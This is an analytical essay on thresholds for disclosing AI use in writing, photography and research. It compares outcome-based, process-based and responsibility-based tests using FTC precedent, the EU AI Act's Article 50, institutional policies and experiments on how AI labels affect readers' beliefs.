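Even the FTC does not base every disclosure duty on deception. It requires sellers of home insulation to advertise a standard measure of how well their product insulates. It justified this rule on grounds of unfairness, because buyers could not reasonably avoid choosing badly without a standard measure. A journal could similarly require authors to describe how they used AI to analyse data so that readers could compare studies, even if no reader had made assumptions about AI use.

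The claim that AI use seldom causes a false belief is plausible for corrected commas and adjusted colours. It is less plausible when a model writes the content, because the model can introduce errors that the maker does not notice. If a model invents a reference, a writer who notices will remove it, and one who doesn't will have no reason to think the report is misleading, so neither would disclose anything under an outcome test. Probably the biggest practical advantage of a process test is that the second writer would at least have to state that a model drafted the passage, and a careful reader might then check the references.

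An outcome test also relies on the judgement of the maker, who has an interest in the answer. The maker usually knows whether a model wrote the first draft, but has to predict whether readers would feel misled, and it is easy to make a convenient prediction. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, people who imagined themselves as writers saw much less need for disclosure than people who imagined themselves as readers.

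Platforms have tried to change creators' incentives. YouTube promises that disclosure will not limit a video's audience or earnings, and it may remove videos or suspend payments if a creator consistently fails to disclose. On 2 December 2026 Instagram announced that it would stop recommending users who do not label realistic AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). It admitted that its systems would make mistakes and said creators could ask for a review. Such penalties give creators less reason to hide AI use, but they don't help an honest creator who misjudges what viewers will believe. The FTC avoids part of this problem because it, rather than the seller, decides whether a practice is likely to mislead.

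A misleading work may need more than a label. The FTC warns that a routine disclaimer may not correct a deceptive message. TikTok bans AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals, even if the creator labels it, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*. A council that publishes a false survey figure should correct it, not just tell readers that AI produced it.

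The outcome test should therefore also require that the disclosure would remove the false belief. An AI-generated street scene in a documentary may be acceptable once viewers know that nobody filmed it. If a work would still mislead people even after reading the label, the maker should correct or withdraw it.

### When silence about AI misleads

The outcome test sometimes requires the same disclosure as a process test, although it looks much more lenient. If readers assume a person wrote something and would care if they learned otherwise, silence about AI leaves them with a material false belief. The maker would then have to disclose AI's part under either test.

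The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a case about shaving cream. Colgate-Palmolive's television commercials appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper clean immediately after someone applied Rapid Shave. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking and would have looked like plain coloured paper on the television of the time. The company argued that buyers cared about what the cream could do, not how the company demonstrated it.

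The court rejected this. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, Warren (1965) assumed for the sake of argument that the cream could shave sandpaper as claimed, but still found the commercials deceptive because they led viewers to think they were watching the proof for themselves. He compared this with inventing a testimonial for a good product, and with selling reprocessed goods that are as good as new without saying so. In each case the seller misleads buyers about something other than the product's performance, and buyers might have chosen differently if they had known.

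The ruling required advertisers to disclose a substitution only when the audience relies on what it sees as evidence. The court considered a commercial in which happy actors eat "ice cream" that is really mashed potato. The FTC's order would not cover this commercial, because the potato isn't offered as proof of anything. The order would apply if the advertiser invited viewers to admire the ice cream's rich texture.

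The same reasoning can identify which facts about AI use an outcome test covers. A condolence letter is partly evidence that the sender spent time thinking about the dead person and the family. If a model composed it and the sender only signed it, the recipient would be mistaken about what the letter showed, even if every sentence were true. A printed sympathy card does not mislead the recipient in this way, because everyone knows that a stranger wrote the verse. A letter that the sender wrote and a tool spell-checked does not either. Disclosure is an awkward remedy for the AI-written letter, since few people would want to send one with a note saying so. Most senders who took the duty to disclose seriously would write the letter themselves.

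A first-person product review is evidence that somebody used the product. If a model writes "I wore these boots for a month" and nobody wore them, the review is false, and it should come down whether or not it has an AI label. If a customer did wear the boots and a model turned the customer's notes into paragraphs, readers still get what they mainly wanted, which is the customer's experience, and they may not mind much who chose the words.

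A student essay is evidence of what the student can do. It may be accurate, well argued and informative, but a teacher who doesn't know that a model supplied the argument will give the wrong mark. What the student must disclose depends on what the teacher is assessing. AI translation would matter a great deal in a French course and perhaps not at all in a geography course that accepts work in any language.

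Many other uses of AI need no disclosure under this test. People read a washing machine's manual to learn how to use the machine, and few treat it as evidence of the author's talent or sincerity. If the instructions are correct, not disclosing the use of AI doesn't mislead readers about anything that matters. The same is probably true of a weather summary or the background music in a shop.

Preferences about labour and art fall in between. Because the FTC takes preferences as given, it could count a buyer's wish to support human illustrators as material. But the buyer must also have a false belief. Suppose 60% of a picture book's buyers assume a person drew the pictures, and half of those would not have bought it if they had known AI drew them. Silence materially misleads 30% of buyers. The FTC gives no number for a "significant minority", but 30% would surely be one. If only 10% of buyers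 made the assumption, the share would fall to 5%, even if buyers disliked AI pictures as much as before. So an outcome test will require different disclosures as AI use spreads and people's assumptions change.

So the two tests coincide only when the audience assumes something about how a work was made and cares whether it is true. Identifying those cases requires measuring what people assume. Surveys on whether people want AI labels don't measure this, because people can want to know how a work was made without having assumed anything about it.

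### Genuine pictures in false contexts

A real photograph with a false caption is a hard case for any kind of disclosure. Campbell mentions Ron Haviv's 1992 photographs of the Bosnian War, which propagandists later passed off as pictures of the conflict in Ukraine. They did not need to edit the photographs to mislead viewers about where and when the events happened, and the remedy was an accurate caption.

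Platforms need a separate rule for real footage with a false caption. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), a version of its guidelines that has since changed, required users to disclose realistic synthetic media. Its misinformation section banned old footage of an attack presented as current, but that section covered only misinformation that could cause significant harm. The guidelines explicitly excluded "simply inaccurate information", so a false caption on real footage broke neither rule if it could not cause such harm.

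Campbell proposes judging pictures by what they do instead of what they are, which means considering what a picture's producers want it to achieve and what its viewers expect from it. This would treat the editing and the caption as parts of one question. An AI-generated picture of a flooded street could go on the cover of a novel without misleading anyone, but in a news report it would be a fabrication.

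This is close to an outcome test, but it is less helpful when the producer and the audience expect different things. A photographer may intend a staged picture as art, while people who see it online take it for news. The FTC's approach is clearer here because it holds a seller responsible for any reasonable interpretation that is false, even if another interpretation is true.

Campbell also wanted news photographers to document how they produced their pictures, in enough detail for others to verify them. The documentation would have three parts:

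- a statement about the photographer's background and general perspective;
- a record of who paid for the project and who arranged access;
- the technical data for each picture, including the date, location and every processing step.

Campbell begins with what a picture does, but he ends up asking for a lot of information about how it was made. This is consistent because an editor cannot tell from a picture alone whether it misleads. The date on Haviv's original files or negatives would have exposed the false claim about Ukraine. But propagandists can copy a picture without its documentation, so the record mainly protects publishers who ask for it.

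The documentation also has a different audience from a disclosure label. Campbell intended it to let publishers and other third parties authenticate a picture, and viewers could consult it if questions arose. Few viewers would want to read a list of processing steps under every photograph.

### A proof that a computer has checked

The false caption misleads people even though nobody used AI. In mathematics, AI can do much of the work without any risk of misleading people about the result. In November 2026, for example, a mathematician used AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer checked every step.

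Readers can accept the theorem without trusting the mathematician or the model. They need a reliable checking program, and they need to know that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar one. Knowing whether a person or a model found the proof helps with neither, so if the mathematician had never mentioned AI, the theorem would be just as certain and nobody would have been misled about prime numbers.

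However, people might have had a false belief about the mathematician. How much of a proof came from AI matters to anyone who awards a prize, hires a mathematician or writes the history of the problem, because they treat the proof as evidence of a person's ability, much as a teacher treats an essay. Disclosure here serves only to give credit and help people assess the mathematician.

Few kinds of work allow such a strict check. A reader of a drug trial usually can't rerun the analysis, so a disclosure that a model cleaned the data may be the only warning that a particular kind of error is possible. The easier it is for readers to check a result, the less they need to know about the process to trust it. A threshold for reliability could therefore be higher in mathematics than in medicine, even though a threshold for credit might be the same in both.

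### The seven cases

An outcome test depends on the audience, so the five written cases have different answers in different settings. The table compares a report that a news organisation publishes for information with the same report when a student submits it as coursework. It assumes the first six works contain no errors.

| Case | Published as news | Submitted as coursework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects grammar | No | Only if the teacher is marking grammar |
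| 2. AI translates | Disclose if readers may rely on the exact wording | Disclose if the teacher is assessing language |
| 3. AI drafts from notes, writer rewrites | Usually no | Disclose |
| 4. AI writes, person skims | Disclose | Disclose |
| 5. AI supplies the thesis | Disclose if readers take it as the writer's own judgement | Disclose |
| 6. AI reduces noise in a photograph | No, if it adds no significant detail | Does not arise |
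| 7. Genuine photograph, false caption | Correct the caption | Does not arise |

Whether an AI translation misleads can depend on a few sentences. Someone who reads a translated report to learn that a factory has closed gets the same fact in either language. But if the report quotes a minister, readers may think the minister chose those exact words, when a model chose them. With a note about the translation, readers would know not to rely too heavily on a single phrase.

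Whether a model supplied the thesis matters most when readers rely on the writer's judgement. If a well-known economist argues that a bank is about to fail, readers may move their money because they trust the economist's experience. They would probably want to know if the idea came from a model, even if the economist wrote every word and now agrees with it. The origin of the idea matters less in an unsigned article that gives all its evidence, because readers can assess the argument without relying on the author's reputation.

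AI noise reduction needs no disclosure if it only makes a picture less grainy. If it invents facial features for someone in a dark street, viewers may think they could recognise the person. A label might be enough for a magazine feature, but a news organisation that wants help identifying a suspect should not use the picture at all.

The report that a person only skimmed is the most difficult case. The table assumes that it happens to be accurate, so its readers believe nothing false about the events it describes. But readers generally assume that somebody at a news organisation has checked its work, and they might rely on the report less if they knew that nobody had checked it properly. Leaving this out therefore misleads them, although the omission is more about the person's checking than about the use of a model.

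## Thresholds based on human review and responsibility

Under a responsibility test, a publisher need not disclose AI's part in a work if a competent person has examined the work and takes responsibility for it. The test depends on the checking because a news report that somebody only skimmed would be just as risky if a tired trainee had written it instead of a model.

Review, responsibility and understanding often go together, but not always. Suppose a model drafts a town council's report on its bypass. An engineer checks the traffic figures. The council's chief executive takes responsibility by signing the report, but may have read only the first page. She will have to deal with the complaints if the report is wrong. Neither of them may understand the report well enough to explain why it recommends the northern route. The engineer would catch a wrong figure, but only someone who understood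 the argument would notice that the report left out a cheaper route.

A responsibility test normally requires the first two and assumes the third without checking it. The best-known example is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, although only one of the article's duties uses such a test.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Some of its duties are to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, or when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical traits. The other three concern content.

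| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking | Companies that provide AI systems | The system generates content or substantially alters it | Process |
| Labels on deepfakes | People and organisations that use AI professionally | AI images, sound or video would falsely appear authentic or truthful | Mainly outcome |
| Labels on text | People and organisations that use AI professionally | AI text informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless someone reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Process and responsibility |

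The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret each of the AI Act's transparency duties and give examples. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

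Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but the labelling duties had no such delay. A publisher must label model-written text that it publishes after 2 August, even if the model wrote it before that date, unless the exemption for review applies.

The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and says about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while everyone else has to show that their own methods are adequate.

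### Machine-readable marking

Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. This is a process test, which depends on how the output was made, so a cartoon dragon needs a mark just as a faked speech does. Work that mixes human and AI material also needs a mark.

Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that leave the user's material substantially the same. The European Commission puts grammar correction, light polishing, noise reduction and translation in these categories. Providers must mark summaries, as well as rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The exemptions therefore depend on how much an edit changes the content, not on whether the result would mislead anybody or whether a person checked it.

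Some of the Commission's exemptions are generous. It treats AI translation as a minor alteration, while Amazon treats it as generation. It also exempts filling in pixels to fit a picture into a new shape, although World Press Photo would disqualify a picture for generative fill. Colouring black-and-white photographs is exempt too, even though the program has to guess colours that the film never recorded.

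Source code needs no mark, even if it includes comments in ordinary language. The Commission reasons that marking exists to protect people from deception, and code is mainly for computers to run. Developers told JetBrains that their AI agents had written a large share of their code, and the marking duty does not apply to that code.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake must resemble something that exists, but the European Commission interprets "exists" to include any person, object or event that could plausibly exist. This covers an invented but realistic politician, but not an elephant driving a car.

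The content must also falsely appear authentic or truthful, but the publisher need not have meant to deceive anyone. The Commission asks publishers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and older people who know little about AI, and rejects judging by an average viewer. This seems to set a lower threshold than the FTC's reasonable-consumer standard.

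In one of the Commission's examples, a company video shows a realistic avatar of the chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The video needs a label even if every figure is correct and the chief executive approved the script, because employees would think they were watching the chief executive speak. The US Supreme Court objected to the fake sandpaper in the shaving cream commercials on similar grounds.

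The context of an edit matters. Removing a passer-by from the background of a picture may be too minor to create a deepfake. But the Commission warns that if AI edits to the background of a journalistic picture are substantial and go beyond standard editorial practice, they may change whether people see the picture as authentic.

This is mostly an outcome test, with the extra condition that AI made or altered the content, so the duty doesn't cover a fake that an editor spliced by hand. Human review doesn't remove the duty. The company would have to label the avatar video even if an editor examined it frame by frame and accepted full responsibility for it. This is sensible, since the video would still show an avatar rather than the chief executive. Satire and art need a label too, but it can go somewhere unobtrusive, such as the credits.

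### Text on matters of public interest

The duty on text covers writing that is available to a fairly large public and conveys facts, knowledge or opinions about subjects such as politics, health or consumer safety. It covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a council decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

Publishers can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has and uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

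Correcting spelling or grammar is not enough to qualify a text for the exemption from labelling, and neither is an automated check, a cursory approval, or an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. For example, an official can approve an AI-written storm warning and publish it without a label, but a self-published AI book on climate change needs a label if nobody competent has reviewed it.

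Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The responsible party can be a company, and its identity and contact details should be easy to find. It does not have to be the reviewer, so the Act allows a division of labour like the one between the council's engineer and its chief executive.

This definition of review is strict, but publishers need to keep little evidence that they meet it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets news organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names whoever is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they do not have to document individual reviews. A regulator may therefore find no record of whether anyone checked a particular article.

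The code also describes the duty loosely. It applies its labelling commitments to text that nobody reviewed *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility, whereas the Act requires a label if *either* review or editorial responsibility is missing. A company that took the code's wording literally could leave an unreviewed article unlabelled because the company is legally responsible for it, which would breach the Act.

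Under this duty, labels on text should be useful warnings, because they are compulsory only if nobody reviewed the text or nobody answers for it. But the EU's icon shows only the letters "AI", plus "generated" or "modified" in two of its three versions. According to the code, the label is meant to show a work's origin, not its trustworthiness. A reader who sees the icon on an article about vaccines would have to know the Act to realise that nobody may have checked the article.

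### A university and a conference

Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use* sets the general principle that staff do not always need to disclose AI use publicly if a person has reviewed and approved the final version. They must disclose it if no knowledgeable person can review the content before it goes out, as with a chatbot's replies.

However, Emory also requires disclosure of AI-generated images and of any substantive AI contribution, such as generating the core ideas, drafting major sections or conducting an analysis. The rule has no exemption for reviewed work. Review can therefore remove the need for disclosure mainly for smaller uses, and Emory separately says that many of those, such as correcting grammar, may not need it anyway. In practice, Emory's policy is closer to a process test than its general principle suggests.

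Emory's sample statement is more informative than the EU icon. It names the AI tool, describes what the tool helped to produce, and gives the name or role of whoever reviewed and approved the content, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to ask.

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, also want to know whether authors understand their work. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they worry that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors might give talks at the conference and be unable to answer basic questions. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (August 2026), the computer scientist Feige observed that works done almost entirely by AI, comparable in quality to papers at major theory conferences, were becoming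 more frequent.

STOC 2027 lets authors use AI to prepare papers, but every listed author must be human and responsible for the submission. Authors cannot submit anonymously, partly because the organisers think authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Despite this responsibility, authors must still disclose substantive AI use, though not minor copy-editing.

STOC also requires authors to submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the results, the main proof ideas and the difficulties. *Author Video Instructions* lets them use AI for the slides and editing, but an author must give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

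A video is better evidence of understanding than a signature, but weaker evidence than a conversation, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The videos are also only for reviewers, so readers of the published paper see the authors' names and AI disclosure but cannot watch them explain the proof.

### The comparison with ghostwriters

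Readers already accept a lot of undisclosed help. Politicians give speeches that their staff wrote, and book editors rewrite paragraphs without getting a byline. If a minister's speech contains a false figure, reporters question the minister, not the speechwriter. Supporters of a responsibility test can argue that readers rely on whoever stands behind a work, and that a model's draft is no different from a speechwriter's.

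A responsibility test also gives publishers a reason to check AI text, because checked text doesn't need a label. Under a process test, a publisher who spends a day verifying an AI draft has to attach the same notice as one who never reads it. With a responsibility test, the number of labels need not grow as AI use spreads. If authors had properly checked every biomedical paper that AI helped them write, none would need a label.

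The comparison with ghostwriters is weaker when the person who signs the work does not know the subject. A politician who publishes a ghostwritten memoir lived through the events and can spot an invented meeting, but a manager who signs an AI-written report on soil chemistry may not know which sentences are wrong. A human ghostwriter can also refuse to write something false, and may lose work if caught inventing things. A model does not face that loss, so the person who signs bears all of the risk.

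Ghostwriting is acceptable only in some settings. A student cannot hand in an essay that a friend wrote, even after checking every line. Medical journals object if a drug company's writer drafts a paper and a professor signs it without disclosing the writer's role. In both cases, readers take the name as evidence of who did the thinking. Ghostwriting is a good precedent for leaving AI unmentioned only when readers take the name mainly as a sign of who is responsible for the work.

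### Review at high volume

A model can write so much text that it is hard to review all of it properly. An editor who reviews ten reports in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If the employer starts using AI and publishes 120 reports a day, the same editor has four minutes for each, which is not enough to check many facts. The employer can still have a review policy and a named person in charge.

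STOC has some of this problem. Its last two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. If one reviewer watched each video, at an average of 25 minutes, it would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. That is manageable, but they would also have to read the papers.

The conference also limits each author to five submissions. The organisers adopted this limit to control volume, but it usefully restricts how much work one person can claim to answer for. A newsroom could similarly limit how many AI-written articles an editor may approve in a day. The Commission's guidelines set no such limit, though approving an article every four minutes would probably count as cursory review.

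### Errors that reviewers miss

Even a careful reviewer misses things. Suppose a draft contains five errors and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so about 41% of such drafts would still contain an error after review. The real figure depends on the reviewer and the text, and fluent writing probably makes it worse. Editors often treat a vague or clumsy sentence as a sign that the writer was unsure of the facts. A model can describe an invented court case as smoothly as a real one.

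News photography suggests that professional reviewers can miss problems even when they work under strict rules. Editors missed Brian Walski's composite and dozens of Allan Detrich's altered pictures, probably because the edits looked natural and came from colleagues they trusted. An editor who knows that a model wrote a draft may be more suspicious.

That is a good reason to tell reviewers about AI use even if readers are not told. An editor who knows that a model wrote the third section can look up every reference in it. Aldawsari's proposal to disclose more to editors than to readers would work well alongside a responsibility test.

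### Readers who care about authorship

A responsibility test does not help readers who want to know who wrote something. If an editor checks every fact in an AI-written article and finds nothing to correct, the article passes the test even though the model wrote every word. People in the experiment by Fang and colleagues cared about who wrote the words.

Supporters can reply that the test is about reliability, and that readers of a council report care more about the traffic figures than about who phrased them. This is persuasive for a council report, but much less so for a poem or a personal essay. The AI Act's duty on text mostly avoids this problem because it covers only information on matters of public interest. A novelist can therefore publish an AI-written fantasy novel without a label, even if nobody reviewed it, although novel readers are among those most likely to care who wrote what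 they read.

### The seven cases

The table assumes that a news organisation publishes all seven works and accepts editorial responsibility for them, and that the reports concern matters of public interest. The AI Act column covers labels the audience can see, not machine-readable marks.

| Case | Responsibility test | AI Act | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects grammar | No, if the writer read the corrections | No | No |
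| 2. AI translates | No, if someone who knows both languages checked it | Disclose unless someone reviewed it | Unclear |
| 3. AI drafts from notes, writer rewrites | No, if the writer checked the facts | No, if the writer checked the facts | Disclose |
| 4. AI writes, person skims | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| 5. AI supplies the thesis | No, if the writer examined it | Probably no | Disclose |
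| 6. AI reduces noise in a photograph | No, if an editor checked the result | No, if it does not change what the picture shows | No, if it does not change facts or meaning |
| 7. Genuine photograph, false caption | No AI to disclose | No | No |

The Commission counts an AI translation as a minor alteration, so it does not need a machine-readable mark. But under the separate labelling duty, the Commission lists translations that a person has reviewed among the exempt texts, which implies that unreviewed translations need a label.

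A writer can rewrite a draft without reviewing it, for example by putting an invented statistic into better English without asking where it came from. The writer in the third case can review the draft more easily because the model worked from the writer's own notes, so anything in the draft that isn't in the notes stands out as something to check.

A writer who takes a thesis from a model passes the test by examining the evidence for it, but may still not understand the thesis well enough to defend it. An editor could check this by asking for an explanation, as STOC does. Few newsrooms would want a 20-minute video, but a short conversation would be enough and, unlike a recording, would let the editor ask questions.

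The fact-checking that the Commission expects for unlabelled AI text would probably catch the false caption. Article 50 does not require that fact-checking here, because a person wrote the caption and the photograph is genuine. The editor responsible for the page still has to correct the caption.

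## How labels change what readers believe

All three tests assume that a disclosure gives readers a more accurate idea of the work. That depends on what readers infer from the wording. Since 2023, several research teams have tested this by showing people the same content with and without a label and comparing what they believed.

### Labels on misleading images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn about its effect. They ran two survey experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. People said how likely they were to share or react to the post. They then did an unrelated task to take their minds off the label, and rated how much they believed the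 post's main claim.

The first experiment had five groups. One saw the post without a label, and each of the others saw one of four labels:

- "AI-Generated", for media generated using artificial intelligence;
- "Artificial", for content that someone had edited or digitally altered;
- "Manipulated", for media that someone had altered, manipulated or fabricated;
- "False", for media that independent fact-checkers had reviewed.

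Wittenberg and colleagues report changes in belief in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely people's answers vary. The label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Both effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the "AI-Generated" label had the same level of belief as someone at the 44th percentile of the group that saw no label. For "Manipulated", it was the 39th percentile.

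The second experiment varied two parts of the label independently. One part described the process in general terms, named AI, or was absent. The other part warned that the image could mislead people, or was absent. The table gives the change in belief for each of the six combinations.

| Statement about process | No warning | "Could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (no label) | −0.21 |
| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.17 | −0.28 |
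| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.23 | −0.34 |

Wittenberg and colleagues state the figures for the two combined labels, and the other three follow from averages that they report. For example, the statement about AI cut belief by 0.18 on average across the two columns, and its effect was 0.10 weaker when the warning was also there. If its effect alone is *a*, then

(*a* + *a* + 0.10) / 2 = −0.18, so *a* = −0.23.

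The label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced belief the most, by 0.34. Adding the separate effects of the two statements would give a reduction of 0.44. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is also consistent with readers drawing partly the same conclusion from both statements.

Other answers suggest that readers treated the mention of AI as a comment on truth. People in the second experiment rated the plain AI label as more helpful for judging whether the content was true than the label warning that the content could mislead. Yet the AI label hardly changed how willing they were to share the post, perhaps because people share things for amusement as well as accuracy.

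The main limitation of both experiments is that every image was misleading. A label that made people suspicious of everything would have looked like a success, because suspicion was always the right response. The results therefore can't show how people respond to an AI label on honest work, which is what most disclosure rules cover.

### True headlines and false ones

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) also tested labels on honest work. Its two experiments included 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate they were or how willing they were to share them. A person and ChatGPT each wrote a version of every headline, so Altay and Gilardi could apply the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" correctly or wrongly.

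Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions of headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones on a six-point scale. Correctly labeling ChatGPT's versions as AI-written lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage. Combined ratings of accuracy and willingness to share fell by a similar amount for true and false headlines, and also fell for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-written.

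If a label lowers belief in true and false headlines equally, readers become more sceptical but no better at telling them apart. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and lowering both ratings by 0.21 points leaves that gap unchanged. For another group, Altay and Gilardi labelled only the false headlines "False". This lowered the accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no significant effect on those of true ones, so the gap grew to about 1.90.

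This is good evidence for labelling false content as false, whether a person or an AI produced it. But checking a headline takes time, while a publisher can disclose AI use immediately. An AI label is a poor substitute for a fact-check, though it may be the only information available in the first few hours.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find the cause of the scepticism. They gave some of the 3,003 participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them labelled headlines. The table compares each group's ratings with those of people who saw no labels.

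| Definition | Effect of the label |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 points |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 points |

People given no definition of the label reacted almost exactly like people who had read that AI did everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked directly what the label meant, participants agreed most with the answer that AI had written the whole article.

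This matters a great deal for work that AI only assisted. Suppose a news organisation labels a report "AI-generated" because a tool corrected its grammar. Many readers will wrongly conclude that AI wrote the report, and some will doubt facts that a reporter checked. Without the label, they would have had no important false belief about the report. Under an outcome test, the label itself is therefore misleading, much as "Made with AI" was on the photograph of the cricket team.

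Participants still favoured labels for most uses of AI, most strongly when AI had written the whole article. Readers thus want to know about AI assistance but misunderstand the usual label. A publisher could inform them more accurately by stating what the AI did.

It is unclear how well that would work in practice. Altay and Gilardi explained the definition in advance, asked participants a question about it, and then repeated it. People scrolling through a news feed would get a few words at most. The effects were also small, so the experiment could have missed a slight penalty for AI-assisted work. Because the last definition combined choosing the topic with writing the article, the experiment can't show which of the two put readers off, though participants' other answers suggest it was the writing.

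### Policy news and persuasion

Headlines give readers little to go on except the label, but Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used a full article in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. The article was about universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum. The 3,861 participants were a random sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. About half saw a note at the end of the article saying that ChatGPT had generated it, with a circular "AI" icon.

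The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. Altay and Gilardi found a drop of 0.21 points on a six-point scale, or 4.2% of the range. The match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that the penalty is real and small. The note also made readers slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but it did not change how much they supported it.

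Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. This reduced the penalty by 0.160 points, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to increase suspicion of the labelled article. Since the penalty averaged 0.163 points across all participants, it must have been about 0.24 without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the distrust, these results may overstate how strongly readers would react to the same note today.

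Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels make AI-written messages less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans messages that GPT-4o had written in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale.

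The AI label made almost no difference. Support among people who saw it differed from support in the unlabelled group by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. Nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it, so they had not ignored it.

Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, unlike Wang and colleagues. This may be because the label Gallegos used, "expert AI model", sounds more competent than Wang's "ChatGPT", and because the messages in the Gallegos study cited evidence that readers could weigh for themselves. But the label did not change support for a policy in either study. A publisher who discloses that AI wrote a one-sided article therefore shouldn't assume that the disclosure will make readers resist its argument.

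### Science posts in China

In an experiment on Chinese science posts, an AI label reportedly lowered belief in accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised belief in false ones, a worse result than general suspicion. The 433 participants rated eight posts about food and disease, half of them accurate, in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts carried a red notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI".

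The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound more factual, but also as poor at explaining things. A simpler possibility is that the notice just made participants less sure of their answers. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people found believable and false ones that people mostly did not, so less certainty would have moved both kinds of rating towards the middle.

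Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with 800 people in China, using health news and advertisements. They found that an AI label had no significant overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, although it slightly increased willingness to share the inaccurate items. Each study used only a handful of posts, so this is weak evidence that AI labels help false claims. It is a stronger reason not to rely on the labels as warnings in every country, because most of the other experiments took place in the United States or Britain.

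### Trust in the person who discloses

Readers may accept what a work says and still think less of whoever made it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result.

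Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined why disclosing AI use can reduce trust. They give the example of a manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may think that this is an odd way to hire, that she is avoiding effort, and that the list does not reflect her own judgement. Schilke and Reimann call these concerns typicality, commitment and authenticity. In an experiment with written scenarios, disclosure lowered ratings of all three, which in turn lowered trust. A second experiment found the same pattern.

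Someone can have these concerns without believing the shortlist is wrong. This may explain why the trust experiments seem to contradict Altay and Gilardi, whose readers stopped doubting headlines once they knew that AI had only polished or drafted the article. Altay and Gilardi asked whether a claim was accurate, while Schilke and Reimann asked whether a person deserved trust. A person may seem lazy or insincere even if their work is good.

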